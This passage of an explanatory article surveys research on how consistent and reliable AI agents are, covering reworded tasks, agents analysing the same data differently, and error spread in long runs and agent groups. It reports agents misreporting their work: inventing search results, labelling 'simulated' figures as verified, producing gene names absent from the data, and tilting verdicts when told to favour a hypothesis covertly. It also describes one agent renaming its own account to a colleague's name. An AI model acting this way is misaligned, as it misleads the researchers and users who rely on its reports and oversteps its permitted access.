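Rabanser and colleagues call it counterintuitive that agents cope well with technical faults yet fail when someone rewords the task. Averaged over the two sets of tasks, 12 of the 15 agents on Princeton's dashboard kept at least 95% of their accuracy when faults occurred, but only two did when the wording changed.

The fault test was probably much easier than it sounds. It made 20% of tool calls fail at first, but the paper's pseudocode shows the testing software retrying each failed call up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and then 70% chance of success. All three retries would fail 10.5% of the time (0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3), so only about 2% of calls would end in an error that the agent had to deal with. An agent that made ten calls would meet such an error in about one run in five. High scores on this test are therefore weak evidence that agents can handle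 a serious outage.

The rewording test may have been too harsh in places, because GPT-4o may have changed the meaning of some inputs. It was told to preserve all the information, but the only filtering the paper describes removed leftover formatting and texts shorter than ten characters. In one published example, GPT-4o changed "3 checked bags" to a few bags "with me", which could mean hand luggage. That example uses a different style of rewording from the main results, but it shows that GPT-4o could lose a detail that affects the price.

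Even so, the losses are too large to dismiss, because it would take many faulty rewordings to explain them. Gemini 3.1 Pro kept 84% of its accuracy on τ-bench, falling from 82% to about 69%. Gemini 2.5 Flash kept only 69% of its accuracy on GAIA, falling from 47% to about 32%.

GPT-5.5's perfect 1.00 on *τ-bench* shows that its average accuracy didn't fall, though individual decisions could still have changed.

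Rabanser and colleagues found that most leading models lost little accuracy when *τ-bench* tasks were reworded, while several lost much more on GAIA. Gemini 3.1 Pro was an exception, losing slightly more on *τ-bench* than on GAIA. They suggest that a slight misreading does less damage when an agent has only a few valid actions. In open-ended research, a misreading can send the agent into a different web search, and later steps then build on the mistake.

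### Are smaller models steadier?

*Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou et al., *Nature*, 2024) mainly warns that larger, more heavily trained models often gave plausible wrong answers where earlier ones had avoided the question. It also found that these models were generally more stable when prompts were reworded, though some sensitivity remained. The paper predates the agents discussed here, and the models it studied are now several generations old.

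In the Princeton experiment on agents, Rabanser and colleagues report that smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, even though calibration, robustness and safety generally improved with size. They suggest that larger models can solve a problem in more ways and therefore vary more between runs.

That explanation is plausible, but there are at least three others. One is that small models may fail more often, which would make some of them look steady without making them useful. The least accurate agent on the dashboard succeeded on only 16.7% of tasks but had the fifth-highest outcome consistency, 0.80, mainly because it nearly always failed. The agent with the lowest consistency, 0.55, had an accuracy of 50.3%.

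Differences in sampling may also have made the smaller models look more stable. The researchers turned sampling off for models that don't reason at length before answering, but had to leave reasoning models on their default settings, with sampling on. Most of the smaller models were in the first group, while many of the larger ones were in the second.

The third problem is that the paper groups models into broad classes, such as "efficient" and "frontier", instead of comparing them by number of parameters. The models also differ in age and training. Google's models allow a closer comparison, because each generation has a cheaper Flash version and a more capable Pro version:

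| | Outcome consistency, GAIA | Outcome consistency, τ-bench |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.73 | 0.66 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.83 | 0.79 |

On GAIA, which has far more tasks, the versions are practically equal. On *τ-bench*, Flash is ahead in both generations, but if there were three runs per task, each lead is only two tasks out of 26. Gemini 3.5 Flash is also three months newer than 3.1 Pro. The semantic invariance study by de Zarzà and colleagues made a similar claim on evidence that was no stronger.

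A buyer has little reason to expect steadier conclusions from a model just because it is small or large. The two Flash models show that a cheaper model can be at least as stable as a more expensive one.

### Does reasoning help?

Rabanser and colleagues found that reasoning models were generally more reliable than other models, although their reliability improved less than their accuracy. The benefit also depended on the task. Reasoning models were not significantly more consistent on τ-bench or more predictable on GAIA.

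These comparisons mix the effect of reasoning with other differences. Most of the reasoning models were relatively new, and only GPT-5.2 appeared both with and without extra reasoning. The difference in sampling would again make the reasoning models look less consistent, so the experiment may understate how much reasoning helps.

Extra effort also makes resource use harder to predict. On harder GAIA questions, the Gemini models and many of the Claude models took far more actions, and most models' resource use varied more from run to run. Two customers with the same request might get the same answer after very different waits.

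### Later models on simple questions

*Humanity's First Exam*, by Kelly and colleagues at Google, tests models newer than any in the Princeton experiment. Its 544 questions cover skills such as counting, basic arithmetic and following simple instructions. One asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

The top five of the 18 models scored 96% to 98% on single attempts but averaged 85.8%, with a range of 80.5% to 92.4%, when all sixteen attempts at a family of four questions had to succeed. If their errors were independent, models with that single-attempt accuracy would get all sixteen right only 52% to 72% of the time, so the errors must cluster on particular questions or families.

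The way the researchers chose the questions makes the models look less reliable than they would be on ordinary simple questions. They took ideas from failures that people had shared on social media, then wrote new questions that a person could easily answer and that would make a model's failure look absurd. They kept a starting question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four attempts. The results are useful for comparing models on known weak spots, but not for estimating how often they fail in everyday use.

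The selection also complicates comparisons between generations. The five models used to choose the questions included GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, all from the first half of 2026. Questions picked because these models failed will tend to make them look worse than later models, even if the later ones have equally serious weaknesses elsewhere.

Visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with images than with text and symbols. A shop would avoid most of these failures if its refund agent read only messages and order records, but not if the agent had to judge photographs of broken headphones, and paying for more reasoning might not help much with the photographs.

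The test gives each model one question at a time, without tools, so that the results reflect the model and not the program around it. It therefore can't show whether the newest models remain steady when they work as agents and have to look things up and decide what to do next.

Current models still differ widely in how consistently they succeed. Kelly and colleagues highlight 12 models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, including both leading models and faster, cheaper ones. When one success in four attempts was enough for each question, all 12 solved at least 98.5% of the families. When every attempt had to succeed, scores ranged from 18.6% to 92.4%.

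## What happens when agents do scientific work?

Agents that analyse the same data often reach different conclusions, much as human researchers do. In most of the tests described so far, each question had one right answer, so disagreement meant that at least one answer was wrong. Data analysis often allows several defensible answers, so some disagreement between agents arises because the data don't settle the question.

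### One question, 29 teams

In an experiment published in 2018, Silberzahn and colleagues had 29 teams of researchers analyse the same records to test whether football referees show red cards, which send a player off, more often to players with darker skin. Twenty teams found statistically significant bias, meaning a pattern that chance alone would rarely produce, and nine did not. *ForkSCOPE* (Balaji, Yeltekin and Zheng, 2026) reports that the teams' odds ratios ranged from 0.89 to 2.93. The lowest estimate gave darker-skinned players slightly lower odds of a red card than lighter-skinned players, and the highest gave them almost three times the odds.

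A team can analyse the records in many ways to answer the question. It has to decide whether to treat skin tone as a scale or divide players into groups, what to do about players without a skin-tone rating, whether to allow for a player's position, and how to calculate the margin of error. Each of these choices is called a fork. Ten forks with two options each give 2^10 = 1,024 possible analyses, many of which would satisfy a critical reader.

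Analysts also disagree about data outside football. The Max Planck Institute for the Study of Crime, Security and Law's *Same Data, Different Results* describes a project in which 457 analysts produced 504 reanalyses of 100 published studies, about five per study. Most reanalyses confirmed the main claim, but all the analysts of a study matched its original result in only about a third of cases. Even very experienced researchers frequently differed. An agent whose conclusions vary on such data may be doing no worse than a group of experts.

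### Nearly 5,000 analyses by agents

Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026), in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, repeated the football experiment with agents and added two more data sets. One came from a randomized experiment on whether AI assistance makes programmers take longer. The other came from US election surveys, which the agents used to test whether people who watch more television news show a stronger link between their political label and their policy views.

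Each agent received the data, the hypothesis and the exact quantity to estimate. It then cleaned the data, chose a statistical model, wrote and ran the code, and reported whether the data supported the hypothesis. The researchers collected 4,946 runs across four models and five ways of framing the request.

A separate auditing model checked the full record of each run for invented results, estimates of the wrong quantity and missing margins of error. It passed 3,303 runs, or 67%. Results still varied widely among the runs that passed, and on the election surveys some showed a positive effect and others a negative one. Since every agent had the same quantity to estimate, the differences must come from how the agents handled the data and built their models.

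The audit deserves some caution because the auditor, Claude Sonnet 4.5, was also one of the four models under test. It rejected 18% of its own runs and between 26% and 48% of the other models' runs. Claude Sonnet 4.5 may have done better work, but it may also have been less likely to reject methods that it would have chosen itself.

### Expecting a result and asking for one

The framing of the request changed the agents' conclusions. On the election surveys, the share of agents that declared the hypothesis supported was 34 percentage points higher under the most confirmation-seeking framing than under the most sceptical one. On the programming experiment, the difference was 66 points.

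These figures overstate the effect of wording, because the last two of the five framings asked for different work. One told the agent to search exhaustively for the analysis that most favours the hypothesis and present it as the main result. The other added that the agent must achieve this by any means and not mention the approach in its report. These two framings are not equivalent to the other three under the definition used here, and an agent that reports more support after such an instruction is obeying it. That is still dangerous, because the agent will help someone mislead others.

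The first three framings come closer to a test of stability. One was neutral, one described the hypothesis as probably false, and one described it as almost certainly true. Bertran and colleagues found only a modest difference between the last two. The framings are still not perfectly equivalent, because the sceptical one raised the standard of proof by telling the agent to expect to reject the hypothesis unless the data overwhelmingly supported it.

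In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) found a much larger effect from belief alone. Their agents, built on Claude Sonnet 4.6, all received the same instruction to analyse the data rigorously. The prompts differed only in a short paragraph that gave the agent an opinion, for example that immigration weakens public support for the welfare state, or that it doesn't. The prompts didn't ask for a particular result, so a sound analyst should have reached the same conclusion either way.

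The two groups of agents reached opposing conclusions on average. They estimated how much support for welfare changes with each one-point rise in the share of immigrants, and their estimates differed by 2.0 percentage points. Estimates from human teams with opposing views on immigration had differed by 2.8 points. Agents with opposing beliefs also disagreed on whether coffee affects health, whether social media affects teenagers' mental health, and whether the balance of gut bacteria affects weight.

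Each agent fitted ten statistical models in each of ten rounds, then chose one of the 100 to report. The records show that the two sides got nearly identical results in the first round. The gap widened as they chose which models to try next, and again when they chose which one to report. At one point, two agents with opposite beliefs had both found a weak negative link between immigration and support for welfare. The anti-immigration agent took it as consistent evidence, while the pro-immigration agent suspected that differences between countries had distorted it and planned to correct for them. Either response would be reasonable if the analyst treated welcome and unwelcome results the same way.

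### Why did another study find no effect?

Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, tested the same immigration hypothesis on data from the same survey programme. They ran Claude Code with Opus 4.7 and Codex with GPT-5.5, 20 times each per prompt. Telling the agents that they believed immigration strongly reduces support for social policy left their average estimates practically unchanged. Claude Code declared the hypothesis supported in five runs instead of two, and Codex in four instead of three, but these differences could easily be due to chance.

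The two studies used different models and measured different things. Miao and colleagues compared two opposite beliefs, whereas Alizadeh and colleagues compared one belief with none. Alizadeh and colleagues also averaged all the estimates an agent produced in a run, which hides any bias in how the agent chooses one to report. On this evidence, a stated belief is most likely to matter when an agent looks at many results and then reports one.

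Alizadeh and colleagues also tried an instruction to select the results that best fit the hypothesis. With it, Claude Code's supportive verdicts rose from two in 20 runs to 18 in 20, and Codex's rose from three to five. Claude Code's estimates hardly changed. The share that were significantly negative, as the hypothesis predicts, rose only from 19% to 26%, which is within the margin of error. Someone who checked only those estimates would have missed the change in its verdicts.

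The researchers trace Claude Code's reversal mainly to missing decision rules. Without the instruction, 11 of its 20 research plans stated in advance what would count as support, and with it only eight did. But missing rules can't be the whole explanation. Even if all 12 runs without a rule supported the hypothesis, at least six of the eight with a rule must have supported it too. Without the instruction, none of the 11 runs with a rule did. A decision rule gives little protection if the agent writes it after reading which answer the user wants.

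A dishonest researcher can get a supportive report by running a neutral prompt repeatedly, and a biased prompt only reduces the number of runs needed. If one neutral run in ten supports the hypothesis, as with Claude Code here, ten runs give a 65% chance of at least one supportive report, and the researcher can publish that one and delete the rest. Each run by Miao and colleagues took about 15 minutes and cost $1.68.

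### What reviewers can see

Reviewers found no major error in most of the conflicting analyses. In the study by Miao and colleagues, an AI reviewer found none in 137 of 160 reports (86%). For 31 of 40 reports (78%), at least two of three human reviewers with doctoral-level training in statistics found none. Reports from both sides passed the AI review about equally often. However, the human reviewers agreed only weakly with each other (0.30 after correcting for chance), so a pass is fairly weak evidence that an analysis is sound.

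The reviewers saw a summary of one analysis, with about as much detail as a published paper gives. That can reveal a bad method but not the 99 other results that the agent saw first. Miao and colleagues therefore propose the m-value, which measures how unusual a reported result is among all the acceptable analyses of the same data. For a reported result t,

m(t) = 2 × the smaller of (share of analyses with a result ≤ t) and (share of analyses with a result ≥ t)

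The m-value measures how often another acceptable analysis of the same data would produce a result at least as extreme as the reported one. The more familiar p-value instead measures how often chance would produce data this extreme when the analysis is fixed. If 1.5% of analyses give results at least as extreme as the reported one in the same direction, m is twice that share, or 0.03.

To find the distribution, the researchers collected 4,392 analyses of the immigration data that had passed review, from agents with opposing beliefs and agents with no belief. About 71% gave a negative estimate and the rest a positive one. They then placed 897 analyses by human researchers on the same scale. Of these, 13.5% had an m-value below 0.05, compared with the 5% expected if the humans had picked their analyses at random from the agents' collection.

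Miao and colleagues read this as a sign of selective reporting by the human teams. That is plausible, but some teams may instead have used good methods that the agents overlooked, which can look extreme on a scale built from agents' work. About a fifth of the human analyses used methods that no agent had tried. The 897 analyses also came from a few dozen teams, so a handful of teams with unusual approaches could account for many of the extreme values. A low m-value is a reason to ask how the researcher chose the analysis, but it doesn't show that the result is wrong.

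### Tracing the choices in the code

An agent's report also leaves out many of the choices behind its result. Balaji and colleagues therefore built ForkSCOPE, a system that finds these choices in the code. They applied it to 204 of the football analyses that Bertran and colleagues had collected, all by Claude Sonnet 4.5, and to 19 analyses by the original human teams.

A language model first marks the lines of each script that carry out a decision and links them to any passage in the report that mentions it. It then merges different descriptions of the same action into one option. Finally, it groups rival options into forks. Two options count as rivals only if one competent analyst could not do both in the same script. People settle the doubtful cases.

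ForkSCOPE found 3,946 decisions in the 223 analyses, which it reduced to 777 options at 317 forks. Most forks appeared in only a few analyses. To find the ones where analysts really divided, Balaji and colleagues calculated an effective number of options:

effective options = 1 / (sum of the squared shares of each option)

An even split between two options gives 1/(0.25 + 0.25) = 2, while a 90% to 10% split gives 1.22. Seventeen forks scored above 1.5 and appeared in at least a quarter of the analyses.

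The method of calculating the margin of error was the fork most strongly linked to whether an agent found bias, accounting for about a quarter of the variation in verdicts that the forks could explain. This choice affects how certain the estimate of bias seems but not the estimate itself, so some agents that gave opposite verdicts may have largely agreed about the size of the effect. In analyses held back for testing, the forks predicted only 29% of the variation in verdicts and 8% of the variation in odds ratios. The agents also chose their own options, so a fork linked to the verdict did not necessarily cause it.

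A reader could recover about 64% of the agents' decisions and 53% of the human teams' from the written reports alone. Between 7% and 9% of decisions appeared in the code but not in the text, although this rate roughly doubled when a different model did the reading.

Missing details like these make results hard to repeat. Alizadeh and colleagues asked agents to reproduce 72 published figures from an immigration study. From a description of the methods alone, the agents reproduced about 1% or less exactly, though they got the direction and significance right for 69% to 78%. With the original code, they matched every figure except for an error in the published table. The immigration study's text had left out four choices about which people to include and how to classify them. Agents vary much less when the instructions are detailed. Bertran and colleagues gave agents the documented method of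 one of the 29 teams in the football study, and the agents' estimates clustered around that team's result.

### Ten identical requests

The runs in those experiments differed in model or framing. *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes* (Cui and Alexander, 2026) instead tested identical runs, repeating each combination of model, temperature and prompt style ten times, for 480 attempts. Six models were asked to write code for a routine job: combine 12 years of public appointment records from the Canadian province of New Brunswick, identify reappointments, and test whether their share of a department's appointments rises or falls as the department makes more appointments. The models wrote their code in one go without seeing the results, so they were not agents in the sense used here.

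The estimated relationship varied in size and even in sign, including at temperature zero. Most of the variation came from preparing the data. The instructions left out two rules the code needs: which of two records with the same date comes first, and therefore which one counts as the reappointment, and what to do when a department's name is missing.

The practical conclusion varied much less than the estimates. Most runs, like a human analyst, found no significant relationship, and only a few would have led a reader to report one. Slopes slightly above and slightly below zero differ in sign but support the same conclusion, so counting sign changes would exaggerate the instability.

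Gemini Flash 3 completed every run when it wrote a single script but none when it wrote a separate script for each step, because it always got a file path wrong at the second step.

### Finding patterns in shuffled data

The right answer to a question about real data may be unknown. In *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science*, Rewolinski, Zane and colleagues (2026) created data for which it is known. They took 11 public data sets, including the football records, and shuffled the values in each column independently, which destroys any relationship between the columns. An agent that still answers "yes" when asked whether such a relationship exists is wrong.

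The researchers ran Codex with GPT-5.2 100 times on each original data set and 100 times on a shuffled copy. They varied details that should not matter, such as column names or a leading remark from the user, and had the agent answer on a scale from 0 (a strong no) to 100 (a strong yes). A data set passed if the average answer on the original data was reliably above 50 and the answers overlapped little with those on the shuffled data.

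Five data sets, including the one on football, passed both checks. Five failed both, and the agent's average answer on the real data leaned towards no for each of these. On the remaining data set, about Californian schools, the agent leaned towards yes on average, with a score of 55.8, but its answers overlapped too much with those it gave on shuffled data. A user who ran the agent once could have got a yes on any of the 11 data sets.

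When the agent did find relationships in shuffled data, it had either misunderstood statistical significance or tried several tests and relied on the most favourable one. No choice of method can justify either. The agents with opposing beliefs in the study by Miao and colleagues failed in a similar way. They still reached opposing conclusions after the researchers had used randomisation to remove any link between immigration and attitudes to welfare, though the gap was smaller.

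An agent's estimate of uncertainty was a weak guide to how reruns would turn out. Rewolinski and colleagues had a second agent review each analysis and predict how often a rerun would give a more positive answer. The rank correlation between its predictions and the actual results was 0.34 for the real data and 0.18 for the shuffled data, where 1 is a perfect match in ranking and 0 is no match.

On the football data, 86% of the agent's analyses leaned towards yes, compared with 76% of the human teams' reports. With only 29 human reports, the ten-point gap could easily be due to chance. The agent's answers clustered around a moderate yes and a weak no, while the human answers were spread more evenly. It is therefore hard to tell from the share of yeses alone whether agents agree with each other more than people do.

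### Do agents narrow the range of methods?

If most scientists used the same few agents, they might all start to analyse data in the same way. They would then disagree less and be less likely to notice a shared mistake.

Alizadeh and colleagues found no overall narrowing. In 20 runs, Claude Code produced 1,058 analyses of the immigration data and Codex produced 359. Twenty human teams, drawn at random from the 73 in the original study, produced 342. No agent analysis was identical to a human one, and the estimates mostly fell in a similar range.

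The number of analyses is a poor measure of variety, however, because an agent can produce dozens of slight variations on one idea. Two analyses by Codex typically shared 70% of the choices that either of them made, compared with about 45% for two human analyses or two by Claude Code. Both agents also chose from a narrower set of countries than the human teams did. A quarter of the human teams included Eastern Europe, but only one or two in 20 of each agent's runs did.

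In *When AI Analysts Disagree*, Gao and Xiao (2026) gave 150 Claude Code agents ten years of trading records for a large US investment fund and six questions about how the market had changed. In an earlier study, 164 human teams answered similar questions, and 58% of them used a method based on relative changes from one period to the next. All 150 agents instead fitted a straight trend line, perhaps partly because the instructions asked for an average change per year.

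The agents shared that method but disagreed on whether trading volume had grown. Those that counted dollars found a rise of 6.1% a year, and those that counted shares found a fall of 4.6%. This choice of measure explained 95% of the variation in their answers. Both answers can be right, because when a fund's price rises, the dollar value traded can grow even as the number of shares traded falls.

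An agent's choice of measure depended heavily on its model. Gao and Xiao also tested 35 Codex agents, and 34 of them counted shares, compared with 60 of the 150 Claude agents. A researcher who used only Codex would have seen nearly all the agents agree that volume had fallen, and might never have learned that the answer depends on the measure.

Gao and Xiao then tried to get the Claude agents' answers to converge. Written reviews by other agents left the spread of answers almost unchanged. Showing each agent the five highest-rated reports had a much greater effect, and among agents that ended up with the same measure, the spread fell by 80% to 99%. But the agents seem to have copied the reports without working out which measure was better. On trading volume, 87% of the agents that had counted dollars switched to counting shares, while 68% of those that had counted shares switched to dollars.

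### Steady answers, wrong genes

Some scientific tasks do have one right answer, and an agent can be consistent but wrong on them. *When Stability Fails* (Riasat, 2026) gave three models a table of gene results from DESeq2, a standard program that estimates which genes are more or less active under different conditions. The models had to select genes by rules that a short program could apply exactly. One task was to list every gene with a false discovery rate of at most 5%, a limit on the expected share of false alarms among the genes selected.

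Each model did each task ten times and gave nearly identical answers each time. The table shows how well those answers matched the reference list from DESeq2. The score is the number of genes on both lists divided by the number on either list, so 1 means the lists are identical and 0 means they have no genes in common.

| Task | ChatGPT (GPT-5.2) | Gemini 3 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genes with a rate of at most 5% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
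| Genes with a rate between 5% and 10% | 0.47 | 0.28 | 0.00 |
| Top 20 borderline genes | 0.14 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

On the borderline genes, each of the three models gave the same list in all ten runs. Gemini's list was right. ChatGPT's list scored 0.14, which is what two lists of 20 genes would score if they shared only five. Claude's list shared no genes with the reference.

In another ranking task, Claude returned 20 gene names per run that were not in the table. They looked like real gene names, and the same ones recurred from run to run. Because the error was so consistent, Claude may not have been reading the table properly, and the result may reflect a fault in the set-up more than poor statistical reasoning. Either way, repeating the request would not have exposed the problem, but checking the names against the table would have done so immediately.

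Riasat also compared the gene lists that each model produced from two wordings of one request. The match scores were 1.00 for Claude, 0.74 for ChatGPT and 0.08 for Gemini. If each list had 20 genes, Gemini's two lists shared only three. But one wording stressed statistical significance and the other stressed effect size, which can reasonably lead to different rankings, so Gemini's low score is only weak evidence of a fault and Claude's perfect score is not evidence of quality.

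### Which disagreements count against an agent?

The error bound given earlier counts at least one mistake in every disagreement. That holds for the gene lists, where the rules fix the answer, but not for trading volume, because dollars and shares measure different things. A researcher has to ask whether a competent analyst could accept both answers before treating a disagreement as a defect.

Some variation in results is a defect even when each analysis looks acceptable. A user's opinion about immigration is not evidence about immigration, so it should not affect the result. Neither should the arbitrary order in which a program sorts two records with the same date. If the request leaves such a detail open, the person who wrote it shares the blame, but the agent should at least state what it did.

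Other variation reflects real uncertainty, and hiding it would make the science worse. Gao and Xiao used agents to rerun ten published management studies in many ways that a separate agent had judged valid. They could reproduce every original estimate, but the share of alternative analyses in which the main finding kept its direction and significance ranged from 0% to 78% across the studies. These shares depend on what the agents judged valid, and the agents often chose stricter tests than the original studies used. Even so, readers of the studies with the lowest shares would want to know how much the finding depended on a single analytic choice.

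An agent can be honest about uncertainty and still reach stable conclusions. For example, it could report on every run that trading volume rose in dollars and fell in shares. That conclusion would be correct, and it would stay the same however the user phrased the question. An agent that picks one measure at random and presents its answer as the only one is unstable because it fails to report the other result.

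Agreement between runs is useful evidence only if comparing them could have revealed mistakes. The 150 agents that fitted a trend line could not show what result a different method would have given. The 18 Claude Code runs that supported the immigration hypothesis could not confirm one another either, because they had all been told to favour it. A reader who saw only their conclusions would have mistaken them for a strong consensus.

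## How does a small difference spread through a long run or a group of agents?

A small difference spreads when later steps build on it. An agent rereads its own notes at every step, and agents in a group read one another's messages, so a mistake or a change of wording at the start can become a premise for everything that follows. The difference can also disappear if a later step contradicts it and an agent acts on the contradiction. In one study of failed runs, evidence against the mistake was usually available, but the agents rarely acted on it.

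### How one early choice changes the conclusion

Take the customer whose headphones arrived on 2 May and stopped charging on 20 May. On most runs, the shop's agent might start with the delivery record. Suppose that on one run it starts with the payment record, which shows only that the customer paid on 14 April. The run could continue like this:

1. The agent writes a note: "Bought 14 April, fault 20 May, 36 days."
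2. The scaffold adds the note to the context, so the model reads it before every later step.
3. The agent opens the refund policy, finds a 30-day limit and compares it with the 36 days in its note.
4. It now considers a refund impossible, so it looks up the repair terms and never opens the delivery record.
5. It refuses the refund and offers a repair.

The policy counts from delivery, and the customer's message gave the delivery date, so the agent could have caught the mistake at step 3. Instead, it used the figure already in its notes.

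Random sampling or a rewording could change an agent's first action. That action may also stay the same while the reasoning changes, as in the AgentDiff experiment, where the drift after a paraphrase began at step 2.

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen et al., 2026) describes a recorded run that went wrong in a similar way. The agent worked in a simulated software company and had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. It opened the user administration page and renamed its own account "Alex Turner". Then it sent its question, addressed to Alex, to a different colleague. For the remaining 81 turns it reported that it was still waiting for a reply, and it never checked whether Alex had received the message.

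### What 99% per step adds up to

The formula for pass^k also applies to the steps of a single run. If an agent gets each step right with probability p, independently of the other steps, and can't repair a mistake, it gets all n steps right with probability p^n.

At 99% per step, an agent completes 100 steps without a mistake only 37% of the time. At 99.9% per step, it does so 90% of the time. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, rearrange the formula to find the number of steps an agent can complete with a chosen success rate s:

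n = ln(s) / ln(p)

If errors are independent and every step must be correct, an agent with 99% accuracy per step has a 50% chance of completing 69 steps. Raising accuracy to 99.9%, an improvement of less than one percentage point, gives it the same chance of completing 693 steps, about ten times as many.

Real runs depart from this arithmetic in at least three ways. The first is that agents can recover. Suppose an agent that is on the right track goes wrong with probability e at each step, and an agent that has gone wrong gets back on track with probability r. In a very long run, the share of time it spends on the right track approaches

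r / (e + r)

If an agent has a 1% chance of going off track at each step (e = 1%) and a 20% chance of recovering at each step once it has (r = 20%), it has a 95% chance of being on track after 100 steps. That chance falls to 57% if r = 1%, and to 37% if the agent can never recover. Recovery also seems to explain much of the progress on long tasks. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026) reports that METR, an organization that measures how long a task AI agents can complete, attributes the growth in that length mainly to better reliability and error recovery.

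Mistakes can also make further mistakes more likely. Sinha and colleagues tested this with a simple task. In each turn, a model received a word, looked up the word's number in a list and added it to a running total. The researchers counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to whatever total it had, so an earlier mistake didn't make later turns wrong. They then edited the record of the model's earlier replies to vary the number of errors. The more errors the record contained, the less accurate the model was at turn 100, and this also happened with larger models. Sinha and colleagues suggest that a model trained to continue text will also continue a pattern of errors.

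Reasoning removed this effect in the models tested. Qwen3 models that reasoned before each answer were about as accurate at turn 100 when every earlier answer was wrong as when every one was right. One possible reason is that they worked out each turn without looking back at their earlier answers. An agent handling a refund can't do that, because it needs its earlier findings.

The third departure is that errors cluster on particular tasks. Suppose an agent never errs on four tasks in five, and errs on 5% of steps in the fifth. Its average accuracy is still 99% per step, but it completes about 80% of 100-step tasks without a mistake. For these reasons, average accuracy per step is not enough to predict an agent's success on long tasks.

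### Do steady steps mean correct answers?

*How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* ran six models ten times each on 19 office tasks. Agents were correct 90.2% of the time where their tool order was steady, compared with 61.2% where it was less steady.

These figures compare combinations of model and task, so they don't show that an unusual run is more likely to fail than a typical run of the same model on the same task. Hard tasks and weak models both inflate the link between inconsistency and failure, and hard tasks did the same in the earlier comparison of consistency and accuracy. Llama 3.3, the least steady of the six models, averaged 0.71 for tool-sequence similarity, while the others averaged between 0.87 and 0.92.

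The scoring also creates part of the link between how alike an agent's sequences are and how accurate it is, because a run counted as correct only if the agent had used every tool the task required. If an agent skips a required tool in three runs out of ten, its sequences become less alike and its accuracy falls.

The study also found that 60% of the differences between runs began in the first two steps, and it recommends checking an agent's first two tool calls against a reference run. But most of these tasks needed only one to three calls, so there were few later steps where runs could diverge. In a task with fifty calls, differences could start much later. The check would also miss the refund agent's error if the agent opened the right record and then misread the date.

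### Where failed runs went wrong

Wang and colleagues looked for the origin of the mistake in 95 failed runs, most of them attempts by teams of agents to answer research questions. In the 88 runs from their main source, the median mistake occurred 18% of the way through the run. The most common origin, in 42% of the 95 runs, was a wrong decision by an agent that had adequate information. In another 26%, an agent invented something, such as the result of a search it had never made.

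In 68 of the 95 runs (72%), evidence against the mistake appeared before the run ended. Agents acted on it in only seven of these. In 41, the evidence was in an agent's input but no agent mentioned it. In another 19, an agent acknowledged the evidence but carried on. One checking agent noted that the distances for some gyms were "simulated" but still reported those gyms as verified.

Even agents that noticed a problem often failed to fix it. Some saw that they were repeating themselves and made a new plan, but kept the false belief that had caused the loop, so the loop returned in another form. In the refund example, an agent might decide to search the repair terms again, still believing that 36 days had passed.

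A language model, Claude, did all the annotation, and the researchers report no check by human annotators. They did compare its results with existing human labels for the 88 runs. Claude chose the same step as the human labels in 40 runs, an earlier one in 37 and a later one in 11. Some of the earlier choices arose because Claude was instructed to find the earliest fault that contributed to the failure, while the human labels mark the decisive mistake.

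The sample also contains only failures. If an agent notices and repairs its mistake, the run will often succeed and so be excluded. Wang and colleagues found no response that fully removed a mistake, but their data can't show how often agents recover in general. In 16 of the 95 runs, the failure also had another cause. A content filter stopped the agent in charge, and the scaffold then produced a final answer that no agent had written.

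In ten runs, all from one type of team, the mistake occurred before any work began. A manager agent passed on a garbled version of the question, or a different question, so the agents doing the work never received the one the user had asked.

### Can a group settle on one answer?

A group of agents can fail to reach a shared conclusion, even when every answer is acceptable. In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) asked groups of 4, 8 or 16 agents to agree on a whole number between 0 and 50. Each agent started with a random number. In every round, it proposed a number, gave a reason and voted on whether to stop. A group succeeded if two-thirds of its members voted to stop, all the agents held the same number, and that number was one of the starting numbers.

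Only 41.6% of 600 runs succeeded, although no agent was trying to prevent agreement. Most of the other runs ran out of time after 50 rounds, a failure that the user can at least see. The success rate fell from 46.6% for groups of four agents to 33.3% for groups of sixteen.

The success rate also depended on wording. With the larger of the two models, 75.4% of groups succeeded under one set of instructions and 59.1% under another, which warned that some agents might be trying to prevent agreement. The first set, as printed, includes a statement that everyone is honest, although Berdoz and colleagues describe it as leaving out any mention of such agents. The comparison is therefore between a reassurance and a warning, and a warning can justify some caution. Still, every agent was in fact cooperative, and many more groups ended without an answer when they were given the warning.

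Both models were small, with 8 billion and 14 billion parameters, and the larger one succeeded far more often (67.4% against 15.8%). *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI* (Anand and Pappas, 2026) reports a similar game with an even smaller model. Without adversaries, groups of fifteen agreed in 60% to 90% of runs, depending on the settings. In one comparison, agreement rose from six runs in ten to all ten when a program removed the six highest and six lowest proposals before the agents saw them. This left every agent with the same three middle values, which makes agreement much easier.

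### What stronger models do

Stronger models rarely fail at such a simple task. *AgentsNet* (Grötschla, Müller and colleagues, 2025) had networks of 4 to 16 agents choose between 0 and 1, with each agent able to write only to its neighbours. Five of the ten models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, agreed in 99% to 100% of cases. The weakest, Llama 4 Scout, agreed in 67%. The low rate found by Berdoz and colleagues therefore reflects the limits of small models more than a general weakness of agents.

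Agreement gets harder when the answer has to be right and each agent holds only part of the information. Gao (2026), in *Measuring Consensus in AI Agent Networks*, tested six recent models on staffing decisions. In the first task, four agents each knew one fact about the coming week and had to estimate how many workers a business needed in three roles. In the second, six agents held facts that included one contract described in two different units, and a new contract and its cancellation. A group succeeded if its median estimate was within one worker of the right answer for every role and its members' estimates were within one worker of each other.

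| Model | Combining separate facts | Handling a duplicate and a cancellation |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 21 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 39 of 40 | 40 of 40 |
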